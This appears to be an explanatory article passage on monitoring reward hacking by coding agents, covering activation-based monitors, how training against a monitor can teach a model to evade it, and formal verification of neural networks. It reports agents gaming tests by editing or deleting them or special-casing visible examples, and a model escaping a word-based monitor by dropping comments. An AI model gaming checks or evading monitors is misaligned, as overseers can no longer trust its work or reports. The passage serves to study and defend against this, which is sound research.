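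To train the monitor's weights, the team collected 173,561 coding attempts. An AI judge labelled most of them by inspecting the final code and tests. The team then tested the monitor on problems that weren't in its training data. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, calculated by comparing only attempts at the same problem.

| Monitor | All problems | Agent can edit the tests | Tests are read-only | Added time |
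|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the text | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

The activation monitor clearly beat the transcript monitor overall, but almost all of the difference came from problems where the agent could edit the tests. The comparison was also uneven because the transcript monitor was a small model with no training for the job. The best transcript monitor that Quan and colleagues tested scored 0.962, though on different data. A classifier that used only simple features of the finished files did nearly as well as the activation monitor. The main advantage of activations is that they are available before the agent has finished writing. Three quarters of the way through the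 agent's last turn, the activation monitor already scored 0.949.

The choice of training examples made a large difference. Some attempts to cheat fail, as when an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails. When Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors to recognise only successful exploits, six did worse than chance at ranking attempted shortcuts on problems with editable tests.

The prompts in this study openly allowed shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt with read-only tests, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of attempts. The monitor also transferred unevenly to other tasks. On a separate set of programming tasks with a planted trap, it scored 0.634, while a variant that combined the tokens differently scored 0.917. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) found that the timing of the signal also differs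 between models, as it was strongest early in the reasoning in a Llama model but grew towards the end in a Qwen model.

### A monitor prepared in advance

Activation monitors are normally trained on activations from a model that already cheats. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, instead used GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly cheated at all. They had another language model write examples of cheating and of honest work, ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, and trained a monitor on the resulting activations. They then applied the monitor unchanged to a later version of the model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

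Among 553 responses from the later version, the monitor flagged every one that contained a hack and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, an AI judge found passages related to hacking in the reasoning. In one of these ten, the reasoning had arrived at an exploit, but the response ended before any code. In a separate analysis that used no hacking labels, the model's internal states began to resemble those typical of hacking before the first passage the judge had marked.

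To test whether the monitor had found something that causes the behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations towards a lower suspicion score during generation. Detected hacking fell from 37.5% to zero on 64 problems. All 12 honest solutions that had previously passed the tests still passed, although more responses ended without an answer. Cutting the tag out of the horse pictures gave the same kind of evidence.

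The example texts described the exploits that the environment was known to allow, which gave the monitor a considerable advantage. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can be ready before a known kind of cheating appears, but it doesn't test the monitor on a kind nobody expected. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the monitor only with other activation monitors, not with transcript monitors.

### When training works against the monitor

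If developers use a monitor's score as a penalty during training, the model can learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat. Jiang and colleagues tried this with several monitors. One that scored code only by the words in it soon became useless. The model stopped writing comments and kept cheating, and the monitor's score on the model's new solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation monitor not used in training still flagged 96% of those shortcuts.

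Using the activation monitor's output as the penalty reduced cheating from 85.1% to 1.5% of passing solutions. But the penalty has to be large enough. If a passing solution earns 1 and the maximum penalty for cheating is 0.5, a detected cheat still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns nothing. An activation penalty of that size had no noticeable effect.

How the penalty reaches the model also matters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their monitor still detected nearly all known hacks after training that only subtracted its score from the reward. In another version, gradients passed through the monitor into the model, so training could directly adjust the activations to lower the score. After 720 steps, the monitor no longer flagged known examples of hacking.

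### Proving that no small change matters

Attacks can show that a network is fragile but not that it's robust, since a better attack might succeed where others failed. The goal of formal verification is to prove that no input within a set distance of a given input changes the network's answer.

Take a network with two ReLU units and the score

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.4,

which answers "yes" when the score is positive. At x = 0 the score is 0.6. To prove that the answer stays "yes" for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, a verifier can first work out the range of each unit. The first unit lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Combining the worst values gives 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.4, which proves nothing. But those worst values can't occur together, because the first unit is lowest at x = −0.5 and the second is highest at x = 0.5.

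The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 0, where the second unit switches on. For x between −0.5 and 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at least 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first unit outputs at least 1 and the second at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.1. Together the two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. If the distance were 0.7 instead, the claim would be false, because the score at x = −0.7 is −0.1.

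This is difficult because the number of cases can double with each unit that might switch within the range, so 50 such units could require 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. Current tools compute tighter bounds to rule out many cases at once, but the worst case is still infeasible.

An annual competition compares these tools on speed and on how well they handle larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. The networks entered ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though the tools didn't necessarily solve every task. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified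 about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The tools had 100 seconds to show that changes of up to one brightness level out of 255 couldn't alter an answer. A language model with 8 billion parameters is roughly 100,000 times the size of those vision transformers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the following round.

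Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier could check only a property that someone has written down as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. This works well when the requirement is already mathematical. For example, one property in the 2025 competition required a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life to move in the right direction when certain sensor readings change.

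Most shortcuts violate no such property. The network that told stars from moons by their position would pass a test of robustness to small pixel changes. A classifier that reads the source tag might also pass if the permitted change is too faint to erase the tag. To rule out reliance on the tag, somebody would have to know about it first and write a property that covers it. Nobody has a formula that a verifier could use to check whether a coding agent solves a problem honestly.

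### Deciding whether the rule was intended

With all these methods, people still have to decide whether a solution is unintended. The pixels sufficient to identify a giant panda included bamboo, which helps to identify pandas in the wild but would mislead a network that has to find them in a zoo. Lapuschkin and colleagues call nudging the pinball table a rational choice if only the score matters.

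In the coding data, about 150 programs with read-only tests passed the hidden tests even though the judge labelled them as shortcuts. Nearly all contained a general solution along with special branches for the visible examples. Jiang and colleagues count these as shortcuts because they train their monitor to recognise an attempted shortcut, whether or not it was needed. A user who only wants working software could reasonably accept these programs.
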